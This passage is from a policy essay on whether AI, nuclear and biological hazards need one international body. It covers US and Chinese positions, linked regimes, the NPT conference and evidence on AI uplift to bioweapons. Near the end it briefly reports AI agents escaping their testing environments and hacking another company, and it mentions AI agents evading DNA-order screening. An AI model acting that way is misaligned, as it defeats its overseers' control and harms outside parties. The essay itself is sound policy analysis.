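The history is also discouraging about timing. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. On this view, a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers see restraint as in their own interest. Zaidi and Dafoe are a little more hopeful, noting that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the bomb led governments to take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive. An AI disaster might have a similar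 effect, but the nuclear proposals of that period failed.

### Could it handle biology?

Much of the worry about AI concerns biological weapons. In September, France told the Security Council that AI makes dual-use expertise in biology and chemistry more accessible, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Chesterman and Hall write that the first AI crisis might be a biological incident, but they give the agency they propose no biological role.

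Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires biologists at nearly every stage. They have to work out which steps in making a weapon are difficult, write questions about those steps and judge whether the model's answers would work in a real laboratory. A computer scientist could run the test, but might not be able to tell a dangerous answer from a plausible mistake. An AI agency could hire biologists for this, as the UK AI Security Institute has done, so the need for their expertise does not rule out a separate agency.

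The agency would have more trouble after the test. Suppose it found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. It could press the developer to add protections or delay the release. If someone had already stolen the model weights, though, the remaining defences would be biological. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would need to screen orders more carefully, and health ministries would need to watch for unusual outbreaks. The AI agency would have no authority over either. Its natural biological counterpart is the Biological Weapons Convention's tiny support unit. The WHO could warn health ministries, but it has no mandate to investigate weapons programmes. A separate AI agency therefore works much better if governments also strengthen biological defences and the institutions responsible for them, which the agency cannot do for them.

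A narrower treaty would also need verification. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans such weapons however they are made, so a new ban would add little for its parties without verification, which Amodei also wants.

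### Would the United States and China join?

According to Brookings, the UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. An agency that included neither country would cover roughly a tenth of that computing power.

The American government has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralized international control at the Security Council in September 2025. He repeated this in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). At the Council again in September 2026, he said that concerns about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", according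 to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* reports that the US administration expects international bodies to produce burdensome regulation and come under growing Chinese influence, and that it would rather set standards by getting other countries to adopt American technology. The administration is also unwilling to impose licences at home. In a June 2026 executive order, it asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but did not require it. It is therefore unlikely to let an international agency impose such requirements on American companies.

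There is some room for narrower cooperation. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the White House was highly sceptical of supranational bodies but open to working with other countries on particular threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November. They did not agree on a name for the dialogue. The White House announced it as a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

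China is friendlier to the idea of an international body, at least one that it leads. At the Security Council, Fu called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and wanted technology companies to submit to public oversight. China has also founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai, and in July 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Participants in a Brookings forum observed that it had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as mostly about optics. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is a much smaller commitment than allowing foreigners to test Chinese models. China would probably join some AI agency, but it has not shown that it would support an inspectorate.

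Chesterman and Hall would start without the two powers, so that neither can delay the process. A coalition could certainly write standards, collect incident reports and train regulators. It might even test American models, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call. But the US government could probably stop these companies from granting access, and it has already delayed the release of one Anthropic model, Fable 5.

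The coalition's other source of leverage is its market, as it could refuse to admit models that the agency had not tested. This threat would be hard to carry out, because governments that fear losing access to American models are in a weak position to ban them. Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU, all represented on the September statement, had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, in June. Participants in the Brookings forum said that many Pax Silica members want reassurance that they will keep their access to American models.

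Treaties can begin with important countries missing. The NPT entered into force without China and France, which joined only in 1992. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the most nuclear weapons, were members from the start.

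## The case for keeping separate regimes and linking them

The United States, Russia and China already belong to the IAEA, the NPT and the BWC. Some people would therefore rather put AI on the agenda of existing bodies than spend years persuading the great powers to join a new one. The nuclear regime would handle the use of AI in nuclear command and its role in spreading nuclear know-how, while the BWC and the WHO would handle AI that helps people design or make pathogens. National AI institutes would test the models and pass their findings to these bodies, which would stay linked. States could still adopt an occasional rule that spans several regimes, as they did with Resolution 1540.

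The main advantage of linking separate regimes is that nobody would have to renegotiate the rights that IAEA inspectors already have. The main gap is that neither the nuclear nor the biological regime would have any reason to act if an AI system escaped its developer's control without involving a weapon or a pathogen. This approach therefore also needs an AI body, though perhaps a small one.

### Regime complexes

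Political scientists call such an arrangement a regime complex. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines it as a network of three or more regimes on a common issue, with overlapping membership and potentially problematic interactions. Environmental policy is an example, with hundreds of treaties and no body that can settle conflicts between them. Trade is much more centralized, under the World Trade Organization (WTO). Most subjects fall between the two.

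The work of linking regimes grows faster than the number of bodies. If every pair needs its own arrangement, n bodies need n(n−1)/2 arrangements, or 10 for five bodies and 45 for ten. The Biological Weapons Convention's tiny support unit could hardly keep up with one partner. A common secretariat would need only one link per body, but it would start to resemble the coordinating council that some supporters of an all-hazards institution want.

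### Six considerations

Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of trade, environmental and other treaties to compare governing AI through one central body with governing it through many. They concluded that two considerations favour centralization, two count against it and two depend on the central body's design. Their comparison covered only AI, and most of these considerations would be less favourable to a central body that also had to cover nuclear and biological weapons.

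A central body can have the political power to make other institutions defer to it. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Without such a body, treaties can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol succeeded in protecting the ozone layer but encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Its parties took almost three decades to correct this.

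An institution responsible for nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI would look even more formidable than the WTO. But Cihon and colleagues point out that the WTO had American support, and that its power may simply have been America's. The five nuclear-weapon states have never given an international body real authority over their arsenals, and they would be no more willing to do so if that body also inspected their AI companies.

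Adding nuclear and biological weapons to a central AI body's mandate would help small countries only a little. Small countries and campaign groups struggle to attend meetings in several cities, and a merger would let a foreign ministry send one delegation instead of three. But the ministry would still need someone who understood uranium and someone who understood pathogens. A merger also could not add many members, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention already have about 190 parties each. Keeping the bodies separate does mean that each must hire scarce machine-learning experts, unless they share them.

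A single institution for all catastrophic hazards could be slow to reach agreement. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. The later talks took longer partly because they involved more countries and partly because they also covered services and intellectual property. This makes the comparison more relevant to an all-hazards institution, which would add subjects as well as members.

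Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central institution could fail all at once, whereas a regime complex fails completely only if all its parts do. If an institution for AI alone collapsed, governments might be unwilling to try again for years. If the institution had also absorbed the IAEA, its collapse could end nuclear inspections that now work tolerably well in most of the world. This seems the most serious consequence of adding nuclear weapons to the mandate.

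Treaties with many members rarely have strict rules. Negotiators put few legal obligations into the Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left anyway. Most parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) accept inspectors, while parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) accept none. India and Pakistan belong to the BWC but not the NPT, and Israel belongs to neither. A merged treaty would have to leave out India, despite its importance in AI, or decide whether to admit it as a nuclear-weapon state. The founders could avoid this by keeping different members and rules for each hazard, but the regimes would then remain mostly separate.

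Governments like to take an issue to whichever body suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. Rich countries moved the rules on intellectual property in trade from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of poorer countries. Weaker parties can do it too. Campaigners against landmines gave up on a slow UN forum and got a ban through the separate Ottawa Treaty.

Linked regimes would give governments many opportunities to avoid limits by referring an issue from one institution to another. A government protecting its AI companies could tell members of the Biological Weapons Convention that a model was a matter for AI bodies, tell the AI bodies that it was a matter for the convention, and accept limits from neither. A single institution would prevent that tactic, but it would leave frustrated countries with no other forum.

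Separate bodies sometimes coordinate without being told to, and the trade agreements that came before the WTO eventually merged into one system. But that took decades, which is far too long for AI. A nuclear body and a biological body might also demand different tests of the same model. Limits on computing power would be even harder to coordinate, because they would affect nearly every use of AI, and it would be strange for nuclear diplomats or biologists to set them alone. Linked regimes would need to agree in advance on who decides these tests and limits. If they could not, that would be a good reason to create a central AI body, but not one that also monitored nuclear material.

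Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body could be better than a fragmented system, but a badly designed one could be worse. They recommended monitoring the existing bodies for a while to see whether their rules conflict, whether they are taking steps to complement each other, and whether they are filling gaps without being pushed. Governments have not centralized AI governance since then. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes AI governance in 2026 as rapidly expanding and increasingly fragmented.

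### The Asilomar Process

The fullest attempt so far to connect AI with the nuclear and biological regimes, while leaving them separate, comes from outside government. On 8 and 9 April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought together more than 100 experts from universities, think tanks, national laboratories, governments and the AI industry. They met at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. The meeting launched an Asilomar Process, and in June the organizers published seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026).

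Most of the principles treat nuclear and biological risks together. AI must strengthen the barriers against using either kind of weapon. Researchers in both fields should make their work safer and harder to misuse, and AI must not help anyone attack nuclear or biological facilities or spread convincing falsehoods about the weapons. Another principle covers the use of AI to monitor both fields. The second principle is the main exception, since it concerns only nuclear weapons. It requires that AI never start or authorize their use, and that people be able to review and override an AI system's recommendations, even under severe time pressure.

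These shared principles do not require a single institution. Berke and colleagues want international cooperation to be "aligned with frameworks such as" the NPT and the BWC, and do not propose replacing either. They also want countries to restrict dangerous capabilities and try to reduce the reasons for seeking weapons. A state that fears its neighbour has very different reasons from a terrorist group, which is one argument for leaving each hazard to people who know it well.

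The fourth principle gives AI developers a large role. They should assess a model's capabilities before release, consider whether it lowers the practical barriers to making or using weapons, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but experts on weapons and conflict have to judge whether it creates a real danger. The organizers therefore want "a standing forum" in which developers and outside security experts decide together which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits.

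This is a sensible division of labour. A forum would also need no treaty, so it could start quickly. But it would depend on companies to bring their own worrying results, and Herzog and colleagues themselves observe that the industry has often stopped short of restricting commercially valuable models. The principles call for legal and financial obligations on companies without specifying who would impose them. They also carry limited authority, because the conference's secretariat adopted them after hearing the discussion and did not present them as signed by the participants, their governments or their employers. So far the Process has produced a well-attended meeting and a statement of aims, but has not yet shown that it can change what a company releases.

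### Objections from Grossi and Lewis

Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, the agency that many people want to copy, is sceptical about global governance of AI. He told Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti, in July that he was not a great supporter of what some call AI governance (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He argued that the world of algorithms was so complex that it was almost impossible to cover what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put all of it in one bag and pretend to govern it. He preferred a practical approach based on some common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading AI companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

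Grossi's objection works against a body that would oversee all of AI, but less well against one that would check only a few frontier models. The more modest proposals for an AI agency would also provide something quite close to common criteria and minimum guarantees from companies. The comparison with Rosatom is optimistic, because Rosatom belongs to a government that has made commitments to the IAEA, while the leading American AI companies are private and their government has made no comparable commitment on their behalf.

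James Lewis, a technology policy specialist writing for the American think tank CEPA, argues that an agreement needs a shared sense of danger, a shared wish to act on it, and few participants, since each additional one makes agreement harder. Lewis therefore considers the United Nations the wrong place to begin. Lewis also thinks that AI can improve weapons but is not itself a weapon, so governments should amend existing non-proliferation agreements and may never need one specifically for AI.

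Unanimous agreement can become much less likely as the number of parties grows. Suppose each party independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, and all of them must accept it. Five parties would succeed 95 per cent of the time, but the BWC's 189 parties would succeed only 15 per cent of the time. Real countries influence one another, so the actual drop is probably less steep. Even so, this is a difficulty for Lewis's own proposal, which would require amending agreements to which nearly every country is a party.

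Lewis could reply that the major powers should agree first and bring the result to everyone else later. One option is a political commitment by the United States, Russia and China not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, although Lewis thought their leaders were unlikely to take this up. Another is technical thresholds, like the limits on range and payload that some countries use to control missile exports. Lewis doubted that anyone yet understood AI well enough to write thresholds that would last.

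Lewis also disagrees with the Asilomar organizers about companies, arguing that letting companies take part as equals of states "risks turning negotiations into seminars". But the Asilomar forum is meant to be something like a seminar, in which people work out what a model can do. Governments could use its findings and still negotiate without the companies.

### AI at the 2026 NPT Review Conference

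Linked regimes can work only if each is willing to deal with AI. The nuclear regime had a good opportunity to do so when the NPT's parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The first draft of their final document included wording on keeping human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many states supported this wording, and several wanted it to bind the nuclear-weapon states more explicitly, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. The Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea were among those that endorsed some version of it (Sethi and Samudra, 2026).

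Russia objected that the reference to AI in nuclear command and control was unnecessary. It was alone in opposing this language, according to Rauf's *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026). On 21 May, the conference president, Do Hung Viet, circulated a new draft without it. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) compares the versions and shows that Viet had replaced the passages on human control and AI with a mention of "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". That phrase stayed in the final draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), but the parties did not adopt that draft.

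The 2026 NPT Review Conference collapsed for reasons other than AI. Viet told reporters that a very important reason was a sentence about Iran, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The American delegation insisted on criticizing Iran, and Iran refused to accept the criticism. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document, and the next is not until 2031.

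The deletion is discouraging because the parties were not far apart on the substance. The United States had just reaffirmed that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that Russia had told the UN in 2024 that it considered human control over weapons with AI an important constraint. If the NPT's parties cannot write down a principle that the largest nuclear powers already say they support, they are unlikely to agree on anything harder, such as rules on which AI systems may advise a commander.

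Russia's blocking of the text counts heavily against relying on the existing regimes, but it does not favour a merger. Russia could just as easily block a text in an all-hazards institution that worked by consensus, so the failure is better evidence against consensus than against separate regimes. A civilian AI agency would also probably have no say over nuclear command.

Countries that dislike this result have already tried another forum. In early December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their nuclear weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. But *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, so none of the countries that agreed on the wording had nuclear weapons.

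## How much AI adds to biological and nuclear danger

Many governments worry about AI in nuclear command, but the argument that AI and the older hazards are converging is mostly about biology.

1. AI materially raises the risk of a biological catastrophe.
2. Safeguards on AI models and safeguards in biology depend on each other.
3. Separate bodies cannot coordinate the two sets of safeguards.
4. One body should therefore be responsible for both.

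Decent evidence supports the first two premises. They do not establish the third, because organizations can depend heavily on each other and cooperate without merging, as airlines and weather services do. Advocates of a merger need evidence that such cooperation has failed or would fail.

### Written tests and computer tasks

AI models do very well on written tests of practical virology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Models that anyone can download also score fairly well. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes one that roughly matched human experts on two tests about viruses and dangerous pathogens, although it did no better than other open models. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model compared beat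 the average human score of 40 per cent on virology troubleshooting, but none reached the median doctoral scientist's score of 42 per cent on a separate test of correcting faulty protocols.

Such scores do not measure how much a model would help a person with no training. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much more AI helps someone do a harmful task than other available tools, such as a search engine. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that two studies from 2024, by OpenAI and RAND, found no statistically significant uplift in planning a biological attack.

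Better models have changed the result, at least for work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several mid-2025 AI models and others with only the internet. AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a factor of about three and a half. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, novices without it 5 per cent and experts 22 per cent.

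The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. AI also made no clear difference on one long virology task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyone was given the most important scientific paper, which removed the part of the work where AI would have helped. But the study may understate what the models could do, since they often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

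### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Making a virus takes physical work, and the largest trial of AI help with that work had much less alarming results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. Using a harmless virus and without human guidance, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use leading AI models with the developers' safety filters switched off, and the rest had only the internet.

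Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (69 per cent compared with 55 per cent), but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes things worse) to 2.62. That range includes a doubling but excludes a tenfold improvement from the AI of mid-2025.

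Researchers also disagree about why AI helped so little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) questions the obvious explanation, that novices lacked tacit knowledge (practical skill that people gain by doing something and find hard to write down). It re-examines the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supply and then assemble them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 (21 per cent) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual stage may have been as high as 41 per cent.

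The mistakes often came from the models, which gave wrong advice on a problem that needed no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, which seems a good reason to expect a larger effect if the trial were repeated today. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5 made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient in a harmless experiment with trained staff, though novices often cannot catch a model's errors as experts can.

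### The developers' own assessments

AI companies test their models for biological danger before releasing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that in 2025 several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make weapons.

Anthropic had earlier said only that it could not rule this out. In 2026 it judged that its model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty" and gave only vetted users direct access to the model. It wrote that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

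A company has commercial reasons to understate such dangers, so an admission like this carries some weight, but the evidence behind it is limited. MCNAIR, which reviewed the published results for Mythos 5.1, argues that the finding about new weapons depends largely on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another small trial, in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either the new Beam model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. The trial also measured only how much more Beam helped than a model people could already use, so a series of such trials could each find a small increase while the total kept growing.

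AI probably raises biological risk, but nobody has measured well by how much. Participants in a discussion summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said testing was falling behind the models. TIME wrote that AI had "collapsed the barriers" to engineering devastating biological weapons, a claim that goes well beyond what the laboratory trial found.

### Production, delivery and motive

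Sceptics reply that information was never the main obstacle. An attacker still has to buy equipment, obtain restricted materials, carry out difficult procedures, produce enough of the pathogen and spread it. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so their trial left out some of the hardest parts. Very few groups have wanted to cause a pandemic. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s but never produced one that worked, despite having plenty of money and trained scientists. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that a fair number of scientists consider current countermeasures sufficient.

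These are good points, but each has limits. On production, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes routine skills, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from the judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. It argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only the routine skills. The essay draws on the experience of scientists at SecureBio, an organization that works to reduce these risks, rather than on an experiment. The laboratory trial partly supports the argument, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, but hardly anyone finished the whole sequence.

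Delivery is a serious obstacle for a pathogen that does not pass from person to person, but a contagious one would spread by itself after the first infections. It would also be almost impossible to aim, which is one reason most armies and terrorist groups would not want it.

The remaining constraint is motive, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people in the world would start a pandemic if they could, and that one in 10,000 such people has the ability. The expected number of capable attackers is 0.005. If AI raised the share with the ability to one in 1,000, the expected number would be ten times larger, at 0.05. That is still small, but the harm from one successful attack could be enormous. So even if the sceptics are right that an attack is unlikely, they may be wrong to ignore AI.

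Forecasters consulted for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift from AI. The difference between the two figures is roughly what one would expect if AI eased one obstacle and left the others in place.

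Trained scientists may be a greater worry than novices. They can recognize bad advice and already have laboratories, so even modest help from AI may take them further than it would take a beginner. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported weapons development (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The cases do not prove that any of the scientists wanted a weapon.

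### How the safeguards depend on each other

An AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous questions, filter its answers or restrict who may use it. None of these safeguards is reliable enough to use alone. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, users can remove the safeguards.

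Specialized biological models, which are trained on biological data such as genetic sequences instead of mainly on text, have even less protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which 3 per cent had any safeguards. Another study rated 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source.

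AI tools can now design whole viruses. In 2025 researchers used one to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, tested about 300 of the designs and found 16 that worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the first case of genome-scale design by AI. Such viruses are harmless to people and may be useful in medicine. The same method may not work for a virus that infects humans, which would have to get past the human immune system. Still, a list of known pathogens will become less useful for identifying what is dangerous.

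Companies that make DNA to order are the nearest thing in biology to a chokepoint. Many of them compare each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that the screening software missed some dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. They ran the test only on a computer and did not make any of the proteins. They then worked with the screening companies on updates, which caught most of the redesigned proteins but not all. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on several tasks, including evading such screening.

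The second premise is true of these two safeguards, because weak protection on models makes DNA screening more important and the screeners need to know what the latest models can design. It is less true of other biological defences. Better ventilation, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and disease surveillance would help against an outbreak whether it came from an AI user, a laboratory accident or an animal, and the people in charge of ventilation do not need to know about frontier AI.

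### Does this require one body?

The argument fails at its third premise. The Microsoft researchers and the screening companies fixed a problem that involved both AI and biology without a common institution telling them to. The two fields are linked in other ways too. SecureBio's virologists write tests that AI companies use. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) describes a simulated meeting of a possible scientific body for the convention, in which scientists from all five UN regional groups discussed AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, runs a forum on AI and biology. NTI also complains that AI is outpacing nuclear and biological frameworks built for fewer actors and slower change. That is a good reason to update the frameworks, but not necessarily to merge them.

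A supporter of a single institution could answer that all this cooperation is voluntary. Gounder makes a similar complaint about the five Claude cases, in which Anthropic chose to block the conversations and there was no legal safeguard if it hadn't. Many countries also don't require DNA companies to screen orders, so a careful company can lose customers to a careless one.

This serious weakness comes from missing rules, not from the separation between bodies. Merging the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit with an AI agency would not help, because neither would bring any power over DNA companies. Governments could require screening by national law and give screeners a confidential channel to the people who test AI models. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* recommends a similar approach, with national institutes for AI safety and biosecurity, controlled access to biological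 design tools and research into better safeguards. A country might well put both subjects in one institute, which is much easier than an international merger because a government already has authority over its own laboratories and companies.

Better evidence for the third premise would be a case in which AI testers found a dangerous capability and told the responsible biological body, which then did nothing because the two had different mandates or could not share information. None of the studies above describes such a case. Even if one occurred, it would justify a joint body for AI and biology, but give no obvious reason to include nuclear hazards.

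### Nuclear weapons and the shortage of material

A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and an AI model can supply neither. Producing them usually requires large plants, which satellites can see and inspectors can sample. A country can design and assemble the weapon in small laboratories, which is harder to detect, so inspectors have concentrated on the material. A pathogen, by contrast, multiplies by itself, and a small room may be enough to grow it.

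*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Risk Analysis*) argues that AI could make nuclear weapons easier to develop. Models might replace some of the scarce experts who design weapons, and might also help with centrifuges, reactors and reprocessing. Combined with 3D printing, they could let a state make parts that export controls now stop it from buying. Other scholars are less worried, because states have often struggled to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different, since many countries will already have people who use it every day.

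The model compares P, a proliferator's ability to avoid detection, with D, the world's ability to detect proliferation. P starts at 20 and grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while D starts at 50 and rises in two steps, to 55 and then 59. As P overtakes D, the chance of catching a secret programme falls, though never below 10 per cent. If R is the number of undetected attempts expected over ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−R).

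| How fast AI helps proliferators | Constant rate of attempts | More attempts when detection lags | The same, with large early investment in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 36 months | 16% | 16% | About 0% |
| Doubles every 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog make clear that these are illustrations, not forecasts. The 76 per cent figure depends heavily on letting the rate of attempts rise to four times its starting level. The model starts with one attempt every 20 years, or half an attempt per decade. At that rate, the fastest scenario reaches an R of 0.40, close to the maximum of 0.45 that is possible when detection never falls below 10 per cent.

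The ceiling of 120 matters even more. It is meant to represent the limits that physics and scarce material place on proliferators, but it is about twice the level that detection reaches without the extra investment. If the shortage of material kept P below 50, detection would stay ahead for the whole decade, however quickly AI improved. The model therefore assumes that AI can largely overcome the bottleneck, which is what we want to find out.

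Its policy conclusion is still sensible. Early spending on detection works very well if AI helps proliferators slowly, but much less well if it helps them quickly. In that case, export controls, limits on the spread of model weights and efforts to reduce the demand for weapons would do more. The IAEA should therefore follow AI closely, which it can do without regulating AI companies.

### AI in nuclear command

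AI could also make nuclear war more likely without helping anyone build a weapon. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* listed ways this might happen in the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. AI might distort the information leaders receive, leave them less time to decide, malfunction, invent false information or give an intruder a way in.

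The resolution demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until countries eliminate nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies to this effect and to state that AI will not initiate a decision to use the weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents included the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that the remaining nuclear-armed states abstained.

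None of the supporters had nuclear weapons, which was also true at the conference that the nuclear-armed countries boycotted a year later. The vote does not prove that the others want machines to launch missiles. The text notes the US-Chinese agreement of 2024 and the promises by France and the United Kingdom to maintain human control. These governments object to other countries telling them how to run their arsenals. Some uses of AI might also make nuclear systems safer, for example by helping to identify a false alarm, and *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) covers opportunities as well as risks.

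The UN General Assembly called for common understandings and confidence-building measures within the existing disarmament bodies and meetings of treaty parties, not for a new institution. Supporters of linked regimes would have recommended the same approach.

### Which hazards are coupled

AI and biology are closely connected at one point, where a model's output becomes a DNA order or a laboratory procedure. AI and nuclear command are also closely connected, but only inside the armed forces of nine countries. AI is less closely connected to the spread of nuclear weapons, and this will remain true as long as nuclear material is hard to get. Biological and nuclear weapons have very little to do with each other, except that AI might affect both. Governing these hazards therefore requires a link between AI and biology and a separate one between AI and nuclear weapons.

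Some of the worst dangers from AI don't involve biology. When OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments and hacked another company in July 2026, detecting pathogens or refusing DNA orders could not have stopped them. Herzog and colleagues recount that Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Cyberattacks are more closely connected to nuclear weapons than to biology. LCNP's *AI, Nuclear Risks, and the NPT* warns that intruders could probe or degrade the systems linked to nuclear weapons. An institution designed around AI and biology would also have to deal with escaped models and cyberattacks, and its biologists would be of little help with them.

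## What inspectors would have to verify

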